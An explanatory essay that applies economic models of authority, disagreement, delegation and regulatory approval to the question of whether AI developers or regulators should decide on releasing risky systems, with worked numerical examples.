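# Who should hold deployment authority when parties disagree about a system's risk

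## What is deployment authority, and why do informed parties disagree about risk?

Deployment authority is the right to make the final decision on whether, when and how widely to release a system, and whether to withdraw it afterwards. The system may be an aircraft, a medicine or an AI model. The holder may be the company that built it, a public regulator, or a private party such as an insurer that can stop the release by refusing cover. Who holds the right matters mainly when the developer thinks the chance of a serious accident is low enough to go ahead and another party, which may have read the same test results, thinks it is too high.

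Industries differ in who holds deployment authority. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly apply their own thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some developers stop a release when a threshold is reached, while others add safeguards. Governments have begun to contest this arrangement. In June 2026, a US directive led the developer Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

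Deployment also involves decisions beyond whether to release a model. A developer can release it gradually, restrict it to approved users, keep it on its own servers, or recall it. The developer can also use the model inside the company first, as often happens with the most advanced systems. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. A regulator with authority only over public release may get involved after the model is already in use inside the company.

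### The right to decide and control over the decision

The party with the right to decide does not always control what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Different parties can hold the two because one has more information than the other. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board they rarely steer, and the board has formal authority over executives whose plans it mostly approves.

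Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates on the principal's behalf. Several projects are available, and they look alike until somebody studies them. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the principal has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the agent has learned it, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts, because it is still worth something to her and a blind choice of her own might be a disaster. Suppose a regulator finds out what it needs to know in 20% of cases and a developer does in 90%. The regulator has formal authority in every case, but it has real authority only in the 20% where it makes its own choice. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9) it approves whatever the developer proposes, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

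The rubber stamp depends on the agent's preferred option never leaving the principal worse off than doing nothing, an assumption that fits companies better than dangerous products. If a release might do the public more harm than good, an uninformed regulator has no reason to approve it. Aghion and Tirole address this problem in a footnote. When some proposals would bring the principal a loss, she can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules the loss out. This works only with hard information, which the other side can verify. Formal authority is therefore useful even to an uninformed regulator, who can use it to get evidence from the developer, provided the regulator can check that evidence.

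### The release threshold

A release is worthwhile if its expected harm is less than its benefit, *B*. The expected harm is *p* × *L*, where *L* is the loss if the harm occurs and *p* is a party's risk estimate, the probability it assigns to the release causing that harm. The condition is therefore *p* × *L* < *B*, or, dividing by *L*, *p* < *B*/*L*. The ratio *B*/*L* is the release threshold.

Suppose that release brings a benefit of 10 and may cause a harm of 1,000, in any common unit. Release is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below the threshold of 10/1,000, or 1%. The developer estimates the risk at 0.2%, so it expects harm of 2 and a net gain of 8. The regulator estimates it at 3%, so it expects harm of 30 and a net loss of 20. They agree on the size of the benefit and the harm, but a difference of less than three percentage points in their risk estimates is enough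 to lead them to opposite conclusions about release.

This deliberately simple calculation assumes that the benefit arrives whether or not the harm does. If the harm also wiped out the benefit, the threshold would fall only to 10/1,010, or 0.99%. The calculation also weighs the harm at its expected size, while a more cautious decision-maker would require a lower probability of harm.

Averaging the two risk estimates does not remove the need for someone to decide, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.2% and 3% is 1.6%, which is too high for release, while the geometric average (the square root of their product) is just under 0.8%, which is low enough. The parties would have to agree on a method, and each can see in advance which one gives the answer it wants.

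A right to withdraw a system is weaker than a right to approve it. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without permission and the principal can stop the project later, at a cost. The principal will step in only when the loss avoided exceeds that cost. In the same example, a regulator that expects a net loss of 20 will recall the system if a recall costs 15, but if a recall costs 25, it will leave in place a system it would not have approved.

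### Interests, information and priors

A developer who estimates a system's risk at 0.2% and a regulator who estimates it at 3% may disagree for any of several different reasons, and what would resolve the disagreement in one case would not help in another.

Informed parties may have different interests. Suppose the developer privately agrees that a release has a 3% risk of causing a harm of 1,000. It collects the whole benefit of 10, but if the harm occurs it will pay only 100, because it would go bankrupt or because most victims could never prove their case. The release is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 to the developer, which would gain from releasing at any risk below 10%, although society gains only if the risk is below 1%. Economists call this gap between the decision a party prefers and the decision that is best for others, given the same facts, bias. Further testing resolves the conflict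 only if it moves the risk estimate below 1% or above 10%. Between those thresholds, the developer expects to gain from a release whose expected harm to society exceeds its benefit. Making the developer bear the other 900, or giving the decision to someone else, would resolve the conflict whatever the tests show. A developer in this position also has a motive to announce a risk of 0.2% when it believes the risk is 3%, so a conflict of interest can look to outsiders like a disagreement about facts.

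Or one side may have private information, meaning evidence that the other lacks. Say both began at 3%, and the developer then ran a test that a harmless system always passes and a harmful one passes only 6.5% of the time. The system passed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the developer's estimate falls to 0.2%. Show the regulator the result, let it verify the test, and its estimate falls to 0.2% as well. Nobody has to pay anyone or surrender any authority; the remedy is disclosure. (It has to be full disclosure. A developer that ran five tests and showed the regulator the one that went well has not done it.)

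The hard case is when the developer and the regulator have read the same file and still disagree. They may have different priors, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. The developer's engineers assume that behaviour in the laboratory carries over to the world, while the regulator's staff, who have seen other products fail, assume that it often does not. *Authority versus Persuasion* (Van den Steen, 2008) studies a principal and an agent who differ in this way. Neither has private information, so neither learns anything from the other's disagreement, and both keep their views.

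The developer and the regulator may still both want another test, because each expects the result to move the other's estimate toward its own. Suppose both agree that a harmless system always passes the test and a harmful one passes one time in ten. The developer, who puts the probability that the system is harmful at 0.2%, is nearly sure it will pass and calculates that the regulator's estimate will fall on average from 3% to about 0.5%. The regulator thinks a failure is much more likely than the developer does, and calculates that the developer's estimate will rise on average from 0.2% to about 2.7%. Van den Steen treats this pattern as persuasion.

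If the system passes, the developer's estimate falls to 0.02% and the regulator's to 0.3%. The estimates are as far apart as before in relative terms, but both are now under 1%, which settles the practical dispute. Parties with different priors only need to agree on which side of the threshold the probability lies. When there is no test that both accept, the matter must be "decided by the authority of one or the other participant," as the organisation theorist Herbert Simon wrote in 1947 in a passage that Van den Steen quotes.

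The wrong remedy can do harm as well as fail. Full liability restrains a developer that puts the risk at 3% and hopes to avoid paying for the harm, but it doesn't restrain one that sincerely puts the risk at 0.2%, because that developer still expects a net gain of 8 after paying for all the harm it foresees. Most real disputes probably involve both self-interest and sincere differences in belief, and the parties themselves may not know how much each contributes.

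### Why learning of the disagreement does not end it

A famous argument holds that honest, rational people should not end up in the hard case. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge is a strong condition because both people must know the two probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

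The proof starts from the set of situations that the parties' common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that the developer's estimate is 0.2%, then the developer would hold that estimate on any evidence it might have within that set. The probability of harm across the whole set is an average of these estimates, so it is also 0.2%. The same reasoning about the regulator gives 3% for the same set, but one shared prior cannot give both probabilities.

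Aumann uses a coin to illustrate how two people can come to agree. Neither knows the coin's probability of heads, and both start by treating every value as equally likely. One tosses it once, sees heads, and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it once, sees tails, and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

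A developer and a regulator can fail to reach the agreement that Aumann's coin-tossers reach, for several reasons. In Aumann's account, two people's probabilities become common knowledge if they report them and trust each other's reports, but a regulator has good reason to doubt a report from a company that profits from release. Knowing the other side's probability is not enough either. Aumann gives an example in which each person knows the other's probability, yet one stays at 1/2 and the other at 1/3 because one of them is unsure what the other knows.

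The theorem also depends on assumptions that its usual one-sentence statement leaves out. The philosopher Harvey Lederman identifies four in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge which prior the parties share, that each revises it by the standard rule, that each knows what it knows, and that neither has taken in anything false. He constructs cases in which all four are true of both people, but they openly disagree because one of the four is not common knowledge. Agreement can therefore fail just because a regulator suspects, even wrongly, that the developer's analysts handle evidence badly.

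Economists have also argued for decades about the assumption of a shared prior. Aumann was not sure of it himself. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, which might count against the assumption, though they might also suspect each other of systematic errors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

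The best reply on the other side concerns where priors come from. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagines learning that someone has put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random. You would want to change it back, so the origin of a prior bears on whether it is reasonable to keep it. He then argues that people who keep a prior that differs from everyone else's must believe that a special process tied their own prior to the facts, and that the others' priors had no such origin. This is hard to believe of an engineer who joined a company because she believed in its product, or of an official who went into safety work because accidents worried him. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Hanson and Cowen, 2007) suggests that much ordinary disagreement comes from people's prior belief that they reason better than others,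 a habit they condemn when they see it in someone else.

This is a good argument against complacency, and it may well be correct, but it is less useful for deciding who should hold deployment authority. If Hanson is right, at least one of the parties is being unreasonable, but his argument gives no way to tell which one. He also grants that real people often keep disagreeing in this way.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

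A rule that gives the decision to the more confident side is ambiguous, because "confident" has at least three meanings, and which side is more confident can depend on the meaning used.

Strength of belief is how close a probability is to 0 or 1, regardless of how much evidence supports it. The developer's 0.2% is closer to 0 than the regulator's 3%, so the developer has the stronger belief.

Precision is how narrow a party's range of plausible estimates is. The regulator might regard anything from 0.5% to 6% as defensible, a range that straddles the threshold, while the developer would accept only 0.1% to 0.4%. Aumann's coin example shows how precision differs from strength. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If each then sees a tail, the first person's estimate drops to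 1/2 but the second's drops only to 4/7, because it was based on more evidence. However, a narrow range is easy to claim, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A developer is well calibrated at 0.2% if about one in 500 of the releases it assigns that probability ends in the harm. A party can be confident that a risk lies within a narrow range and still be badly calibrated. A forecaster who gives every system the industry's average accident rate can be well calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use because they don't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

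Calibration is the only one of these that an outsider can check against events, and for rare harms the check requires a long record. Over 100 comparable and independent releases, the chance of seeing no harm is about 82% if the developer's estimate of 0.2% per release is right, and about 5% if the regulator's estimate of 3% is right. Seeing no harm in 100 releases would be strong evidence for the developer's estimate over the regulator's. Seeing none in five would be almost no evidence, since that would happen about 86% of the time even if the risk were 3%. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for some of the gravest harms, such as humans losing control of an AI system.

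## When should a regulator leave the decision to a developer that knows more?

Suppose the developer and the regulator start from the same prior, and the developer then runs tests that the regulator cannot repeat or check. The developer now knows more about the system, but it also wants a wider release than is good for everyone else, and the regulator knows this. The regulator can either keep the decision and work with whatever the developer chooses to tell it, or hand the decision to the developer, which will use everything it knows to serve its own interests.

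Economists usually study this choice in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The decision is how widely to release a system, with levels from 0 (nobody gets it) to 1 (everybody does). The best level depends on how safe the system is. The developer knows the best level, while the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Society's loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and the best one, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The developer always wants the best level plus *b*, where *b* is its bias. The regulator cannot pay the developer for honesty.

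### Deciding after hearing the developer

Under full delegation the developer overshoots the best scale by *b* every time, so the loss is *b*², or 0.010 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.090 for a bias of 0.3. A regulator that ignores the developer does best by choosing 0.5, and its average loss is then the variance of the best scale, 1/12 or about 0.083.

The regulator could also ask the developer for advice and then decide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this arrangement in 1982. Economists call it cheap talk because the developer can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify its statements. The regulator cannot rely on exact reports, because if it accepted the developer's number, the developer would add *b* to it. If the regulator subtracted *b*, the developer would add 2*b*, and so on.

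A biased developer can still be truthful if its reports are vague. Suppose its bias is 0.1 and it says only "narrow", when the best scale is below 0.3, or "wide", when it is above. The regulator then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the best scale is exactly 0.3, the developer would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers the narrow release when the best scale is below 0.3 and the wide one when it is above, so it tells the truth. The regulator still doesn't know where in the range the best scale lies, so the squared difference between its choice and the best scale averages (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

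Crawford and Sobel showed that a larger bias allows fewer distinct messages. In this example, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so two messages require a bias below 1/4 and three require one below 1/12. At a bias of 0.3, the developer's words carry no information, and the regulator's expected loss returns to 0.083.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegation with communication and finds that the better-informed party should decide unless its interests diverge too far relative to the other's uncertainty. *Authority in a Theory of the Firm* (Deimen and Szalay, 2020) states that in the Crawford and Sobel model, delegation is better whenever meaningful communication is possible. In the uniform example, communication with *N* messages has an expected loss of 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, where *b* is the difference between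 the two parties' preferred decisions. When *N* is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least *b*², which is the entire expected loss from delegation. In this model, therefore, if a developer's interests are close enough to the regulator's for its advice to be informative, the regulator does better to let the developer decide.

Delegating produces a smaller loss than ignoring the developer until *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. That limit falls as the regulator builds its own expertise, even if the developer doesn't change. If the regulator's staff could halve the range that might contain the best scale, the loss from ignoring the developer would fall to a quarter of its previous value, about 0.021. Delegating to a developer with a bias of 0.2 would then be the worse choice, because its loss is 0.040.

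The case for delegation also depends on what the developer knows. Deimen and Szalay study a firm whose sales unit has private information about demand, which everyone in the firm cares about in the same way, and about its own costs, which matter mostly to the unit itself. The more uncertain demand is, the stronger the owner's reason to let the sales unit decide. By analogy, a developer's private knowledge of how its system fails is a better reason to delegate than its knowledge of its own budget.

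### Delegation below a ceiling

The regulator can do better than full delegation or full control by fixing a set of permitted decisions and letting the developer choose freely within it. Bengt Holmström considered this arrangement between a principal and an agent in his work on delegation, which dates from 1977. If the developer always wants to release too widely, the regulator only needs to cap how wide the release can be.

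Under a ceiling *c*, the developer chooses the best scale plus *b* whenever that is below *c*, and otherwise chooses *c*. Raising the ceiling slightly changes the outcome only when the ceiling binds, which happens when the best scale is between *c* − *b* and 1. The regulator should therefore set *c* at the average best scale in those cases, (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, and solving for *c* gives 1 − *b*. The developer overshoots by *b* in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases, which adds *b*²(1 − 2*b*) to the loss. In the rest, the ceiling ranges evenly from *b* above the best scale to *b* below it, which adds 2*b*³/3. The total loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

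| Developer's bias | Developer decides freely | Regulator decides after cheap talk | Developer decides below a ceiling of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

The ceiling produces a smaller loss than either full delegation or control by the regulator at every bias between 0 and 0.5. Its advantage over full delegation is small when the bias is small, but at 0.3, where delegation and control produce about the same loss, the ceiling cuts that loss by more than a third. When the bias reaches 0.5, the ceiling has also fallen to 0.5 and the developer always chooses it, so the regulator is in effect deciding alone.

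Holmström proved that no other set of permitted decisions does better than an interval in this example. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991) showed that this remains true if the bias varies a little with the facts, but that if it varies a lot, the regulator should offer just two options. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) considered more general preferences and found that an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

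All of this depends on the regulator keeping its word. If a developer with a bias of 0.1 chooses a scale of 0.5, the regulator can work out that the best scale is 0.4 and will want to cut the release back. A developer that expects the cut will ask for more, which returns the two to cheap talk. A law that fixes the developer's discretion in advance would prevent this, and the regulator's concern for its reputation might too. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a long-lived principal that faces a series of short-lived agents, and finds that delegation up to a threshold is optimal when the bias is small.

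Dessein describes another remedy, giving the decision to an intermediary. Say the developer's bias is 0.3 and the regulator appoints a body with a bias of 0.15, perhaps a testing organisation with industry members on its board. The developer's bias relative to the intermediary is only 0.15, so it can now communicate some information, using two possible messages. The regulator's expected loss is about 0.066, including the loss from the intermediary's own bias. This is lower than under full delegation or full control, but higher than under the ceiling.

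### A bias the regulator does not know

The ceiling calculation used the exact value of *b*, but a regulator rarely knows how much a company's judgement is biased towards release. This uncertainty is harmful because losses grow with the square of the gap.

If a developer is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4, its average bias is 0.2, but full delegation produces a loss of 0.080, twice the loss with a known bias of 0.2. Cheap talk now does better, with a loss of about 0.061. An unbiased developer says "narrow" when the best scale is below about 0.38, and a biased one always says "wide". The regulator sets the scale at 0.19 after "narrow" and 0.57 after "wide". *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) credits this reversal of Dessein's ranking to a 2000 paper by Marco Ottaviani. It also cites later work in which the agent knows only part of what matters, and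 either delegation or cheap talk can do better even when the bias is small.

The best ceiling falls from 0.80 to about 0.72, and its loss is 0.044, well below the loss under either alternative. So a regulator that is unsure about a developer's motives should tighten the ceiling, but need not take over the whole decision.

The model also assumes that the developer knows the best scale. If it acts instead on an estimate with random error, the variance of that error adds to the expected loss from delegation. With a bias of 0.1, delegation is worse than ignoring the developer once the typical error exceeds about 0.27. A developer that shared the regulator's prior would allow for weak evidence by staying near the middle of the scale. A developer with a different prior may not, and the regulator may be unable to tell it from one that knows more.

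### When the only choice is yes or no

Delegation's advantage over communication depends heavily on the decision having many possible levels. Garfagnini and colleagues studied a principal who can only accept or reject a project, and found that she loses nothing by keeping authority. When the agent's advice is informative, she follows it and gets the same outcome as under delegation. When it isn't, she rejects the project, which is better than letting the agent accept it.

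The running example, with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 1,000, shows why. The developer that would pay only 100 of the harm gains from release at any risk below 10%. Suppose its tests can produce a risk estimate of 0.2%, 3% or 20%. It recommends release in the first two cases and advises against it in the third. The regulator sees only the recommendation, so it cannot tell an estimate of 0.2% from one of 3%. If 0.2% is four times as common as 3%, the average risk when the developer recommends release is 0.76%, which is below the release threshold of 1%, and the regulator should agree. If the two are equally common, the average is 1.6%, and the regulator should refuse every time, because delegation would lose society 6 per release on average.

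When the only options are to release a system or withhold it, delegating the decision uses no more of the developer's information than asking for a recommendation, because the recommendation already reflects everything the developer would have used in deciding. Delegation does use more when the decision is on a sliding scale, because vague advice leaves out details that the developer would have acted on itself.

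Garfagnini and colleagues also consider a principal, here the regulator, who has some evidence of her own. Keeping authority and asking the developer for a recommendation is then strictly better for her than looking at her own evidence and deciding whether to delegate. It is also better than requiring both parties to vote for release. Under that rule, the developer's vote for release matters only if the regulator also votes for it, so the developer can be less careful, knowing that the regulator's evidence must be favourable too. Requiring joint approval can therefore make each party less careful.

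It is less clear whether a regulator that delegates should keep a veto. Dessein found that a principal who keeps one usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that fears a veto has reason to shape its proposals to avoid one, which can lose some of the information that delegation was meant to use. But Anthony Marino (2007), as Garfagnini and colleagues report, found a case in which a veto is better even when the agent's bias is small, because it deters the agent from proposing certain poor projects. For hazardous products, deterrence seems more important, since one very bad release can do more harm than trimming or delaying many good ones.

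The power to investigate can also improve what people say before any investigation takes place. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) considers a committee whose members promote their own ideas and which can spend resources to check their claims. When one leader decides, members with mediocre ideas tend not to challenge the leader's choice, so the claims members do make are more informative. A regulator with final authority and the means to audit might benefit in the same way, although Dessein's committee members are equals, unlike a regulator and a company.

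### When the developer pays for the evidence

So far we have assumed that the developer has its information from the start. In practice it pays for tests one at a time and can stop whenever it likes, so the approval rules also affect how much anyone learns. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this in *Research and the Approval Process*, with drug regulation in mind. The company pays for research whose results are public, and it wants approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both start with the same prior, and each result moves their shared estimate up or down until the company gives up or the regulator approves.

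Suppose that, in the running example, the developer and regulator both start with a risk estimate of 3%. The developer decides when to stop testing and may apply only once, and the regulator must then approve or reject the system. The regulator will approve at any estimate up to 1%, so the developer stops as soon as the estimate reaches 1%, because further tests could only put the approval at risk. If tests were free and the estimate never fell to 1%, the developer would keep testing until it was certain the system was harmful. Since the estimate must average 3% across all possible outcomes, it reaches 1% in 97 out of 99 cases, or about 98%. Every approved system then carries a 1% risk, at which the expected harm equals the benefit, and about a third of all harmful systems are approved.

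If tests were free and nothing were lost by waiting, the regulator should insist on testing until the truth is known, and it would make no mistakes. But when tests are costly, the developer will abandon a system once approval looks too unlikely. If it gives up when the probability of harm reaches 6%, then 60% of systems are approved, and 94 of every 100 it abandons would have done no harm. A stricter standard makes approval less likely, so the developer gives up earlier. If, say, requiring the probability of harm to fall to 0.5% makes the developer give up at 5%, only 44% of systems are approved.

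Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, described above, the developer controls the testing and applies once. In the second, the regulator can keep asking for more evidence but can't promise when it will be satisfied. Because it doesn't pay for the tests, it asks for a lot of them, and the developer, foreseeing this, gives up sooner. In the third, the regulator commits in advance to a fixed standard. It chooses a milder standard than it would otherwise have insisted on, because the promise keeps the developer testing after bad results. Both sides are better off with the commitment than without it.

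They link these arrangements to American drug law. In the early twentieth century, companies put drugs on the market and left doctors and patients to judge them. Congress began requiring safety data before sale in 1938, after about 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, amendments let the agency set standards before research began.

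Their most surprising result is that letting the company control the testing produces the highest total welfare of the three arrangements when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough. Total welfare counts the company's profit and research costs as well as the regulator's gains and losses. All three arrangements lead to too many abandoned products, but company control leads to the fewest. A regulator that considers only users' interests is also stricter than total welfare justifies. If users gain 10 and the developer makes a further profit of 5, counting both raises the threshold from 1% to 1.5%.

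This supports developers' authority less than it may appear to. The developer decides when testing stops, but the regulator still makes the final decision, and the developer can never release a system that the regulator expects to do net harm. The conclusion also counts a unit of company profit as equal to a unit of harm to someone else. That makes good sense for a drug company and its patients if the patients benefit from the drug, but less sense if the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the release.

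Henry and Ottaviani also find a reason to give authority to someone stricter than society as a whole. Suppose a company controls the testing, and an official who weighs profits and users' interests equally decides on approval. The company will stop testing at the official's break-even point, where approval brings society no net benefit, so any money spent on getting there was wasted. If the official lets users' representatives decide instead, the company must either produce stronger evidence or not begin. This can raise total welfare when the product looks unpromising at the start. An official who can commit to a standard doesn't need to delegate, since she can announce one strict enough to discourage the research.

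### Standards that move with the evidence

When a developer facing a fixed approval standard gets results poor enough to consider quitting, the regulator would often rather relax the standard than lose the remaining evidence. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, derived the best approval rule when the developer can quit at any time. Under that rule, the standard relaxes as the results get worse.

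The regulator loosens its standard after poor results because the developer pays for the tests and can quit. Suppose the regulator has promised to approve at a risk estimate of 0.4%, but poor results have pushed the estimate up to 5% and the developer is about to quit. If it quits, society gets nothing. If the regulator offers to approve at 0.6% instead, the developer may continue, and an approval at 0.6% is still worth 4 in expectation. Each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator concedes just enough to keep the developer testing, and it doesn't take the concession back when results improve. Once the evidence is so bad that another concession isn't worth making, the regulator rejects the system. When both sides have the same information, no concession goes beyond the regulator's break-even point, which is 1% here.

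This implies that approvals after long testing should turn out to be mistakes more often than quick approvals. McClellan points out that letting a company run another trial with the same pass mark after a failed one relaxes the standard in this way, because the earlier failure means that an equally good result leaves more doubt. He also cites the FDA's 2018 proposal to lower the approval standard for Alzheimer's drugs after a long series of failures discouraged companies from running trials.

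The best rule changes if the developer has private information before testing starts. A developer that claims to be optimistic may get a fast track, with an easy standard at first. If its results fall below a set level, the standard becomes much stricter. A developer that has exaggerated its optimism knows that bad results are more likely than the regulator thinks, so it has more to fear from this change. McClellan sees the same pattern in the FDA's Fast Track and Accelerated Approval programmes, which ask for less evidence and can remove a drug after a disappointing trial. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the FDA follows this pattern for the reasons given in the model.

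The fast track requires a regulator that keeps its promises, even when that means approving a less promising product at an expected loss. McClellan argues that the FDA is credible because it reviews so many drugs that breaking one promise would harm its dealings with later applicants. A regulator that reviews only a few large releases a year has less to lose by breaking its word, so developers have less reason to trust it.

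### Releases that can be reversed

Both models of approval treat the decision as final. Ceilings instead assume that a release can be partial, and partial releases are most useful when they also produce evidence. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), add a second phase in which learning continues after approval and bad news can lead to withdrawal. They ask what mix of testing before approval and learning after it is best.

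In the running example, full release at a risk estimate of 3% has an expected net loss of 20. Suppose instead that the developer first releases the system to a tenth of its users, and that a harmful system is detected and stopped at that stage, after doing a tenth of the harm, while a harmless one goes on to full release. Society then has a 97% chance of gaining the full benefit of 10 and a 3% chance of gaining 1 and losing 100, for an expected net gain of about 6.7. The regulator can therefore agree to the limited release without changing its risk estimate.

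The regulator also needs less of the developer's private information in this case, because the limited release will produce evidence that both can see. But the calculation holds only if the harm appears early, grows in proportion to use, and stops when the developer withdraws the system. If the harm appears only at full scale, or continues after a recall, the regulator's expected loss is again 20.

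## Who should decide when neither party knows more and they still disagree?

The argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows more than the regulator, so the argument no longer applies once both have seen the same evidence. If they still disagree, each can expect the other to make the worse decision while accepting that the other is honest and competent.

Van den Steen (2010), in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, studied who should get control when two parties disagree and neither knows more. Two players share a project that pays more if the decisions about it are right. They can't fix the decisions by contract, but they can agree in advance on who will make each one and how to divide the income. They have different priors about which decisions are right, and both know it. The players settle control by Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation. When they can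 pay each other, they choose the arrangement with the highest total value by their own estimates and split the gain.

### What control is worth

A player values control because it expects to decide better than the other player would. Suppose a developer and an investor own a project together, and one decision has two options, of which one is right. The developer has a strength of belief of 0.9, meaning that it expects to be right 90% of the time. If the investor decides, the developer gives the decision only even odds of being right, because it doesn't yet know which option the investor will favour and sees no link between the investor's opinion and the truth. Control is therefore worth

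share of income × (strength of belief − ½) × gain from being right.

Suppose the gain from being right is 100 and the investor's strength of belief is 0.6. With equal shares of the income, control is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 to the developer and 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 to the investor. If the investor starts with control, the developer can buy it for any price between 5 and 20, and both will think they are better off.

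If the developer has 15% of the income and the investor 85%, control is worth 6 to the developer and 8.5 to the investor. The investor then gets control, despite being less confident, because it has much more at stake. With these beliefs, the developer gets control only if its share is above 20%.

The formula also explains why disagreements about new technology often become disputes over who is in charge. Van den Steen found that more disagreement, which may come from fundamental uncertainty, makes control more valuable to everyone. If the investor's strength of belief rose from 0.6 to 0.9, control would be worth 20 to the investor as well. Players have more reason to fight over the decision when they hold firm and opposite views, because each expects a much worse result if the other decides.

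### Income and control in one hand

If the players can also trade shares of the income, one of them should end up with all of the income and all of the control. Once the developer has control, it expects the project to pay 90 on average, while the investor expects 50. Each percentage point of income is worth 0.9 to the developer and 0.5 to the investor, so the developer buys the investor out. A player with more of the income also cares more about the decision and will pay more to make it. The best owner may differ between projects, because someone with firm views about one may have none about another.

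The result would be different if the strength of each player's belief came from private information and a shared prior. Suppose both players accept that the developer's evidence leads to the right option 90% of the time and the investor's 60% of the time. Whatever the investor's share of the income, it then wants the developer to decide. Both expect the project to pay 90, and neither needs to buy the other out. The table shows the project's total value, which is the sum of what each player thinks its own share is worth.

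| Developer's share of income | Who decides | Total value with differing priors | Total value with private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Developer | 90 | 90 |
| 50% | Developer | 70 | 90 |
| 50% | Investor | 55 | 60 |
| 15% | Developer | 56 | 90 |
| 15% | Investor | 58.5 | 60 |
| 0% | Investor | 60 | 60 |

When the parties have different priors, the division of income affects both the total and who should decide. If one party instead has private information, the division makes no difference to the total, and the developer should always decide. So a rule that gives authority to whoever has the most at stake makes sense when the parties' priors differ, but would be a mistake if one of them simply knew more.

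The bargain gives ownership to the more confident party, whether or not its belief is accurate. Suppose the developer is right only half the time, while the investor is right 60% of the time, as it believes. The project would then pay 50 on average under the developer and 60 under the investor. The developer would still end up owning everything, because it bids based on the 90 it expects. The arrangement maximises welfare only in the sense that each player is better off by its own probabilities.

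That standard is easier to defend for a private deal, because neither player has been deceived, both consent, and any other standard would need a judge who knows which of them is right. It is much harder to defend if the harm falls on people who had no part in the deal and whose probability estimates nobody considered.

### The running example as a bargain

The original formula treats mistaken releases and mistaken refusals as equally harmful, but a mistaken release does far more harm. Even the regulator expects release to turn out well 97% of the time, so the comparison has to use what each party expects to gain from getting its way, as well as how sure it is of the facts.

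The developer estimates that release is worth 8 more than no release, while the regulator estimates that it is worth 20 less. If each bore half of all the consequences, good and bad, control would be worth 4 to the developer and 10 to the regulator, so the regulator would get it. Even though the developer has the stronger belief, it would get control only if it bore more than 20/28, or about 71%, of the consequences.

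If a developer would pay for only 100 of the harm, control is worth 9.8 to it (10 minus 0.2% of 100). The public would bear the other 900, so by the regulator's estimate it should be willing to pay 27 (3% of 900) to prevent the release. The public would outbid the developer in an auction for control, but no such auction takes place. Regulators get their authority from statutes, and potential victims rarely know who they are. Legislators could at most use the model as a guide to what a statute might aim for.

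### More than one decision

One body need not make all the decisions involved in a release. Van den Steen found that, when the division of income is fixed, the same player should control decisions that complement each other, and different players should control decisions that can substitute for each other.

Suppose the developer and the investor have equal shares and the same strengths of belief as before, 0.9 and 0.6, but the project now involves two separate decisions and pays 100 only if both are right. If the developer makes both, it puts the chance of success at 81% and the investor puts it at 25%, so the total value is 53. If they make one each, the developer puts the chance at 45% and the investor at 30%, and the total falls to 37.5. A party that trusts its own judgement expects to gain more from making the second decision when it has also made the first.

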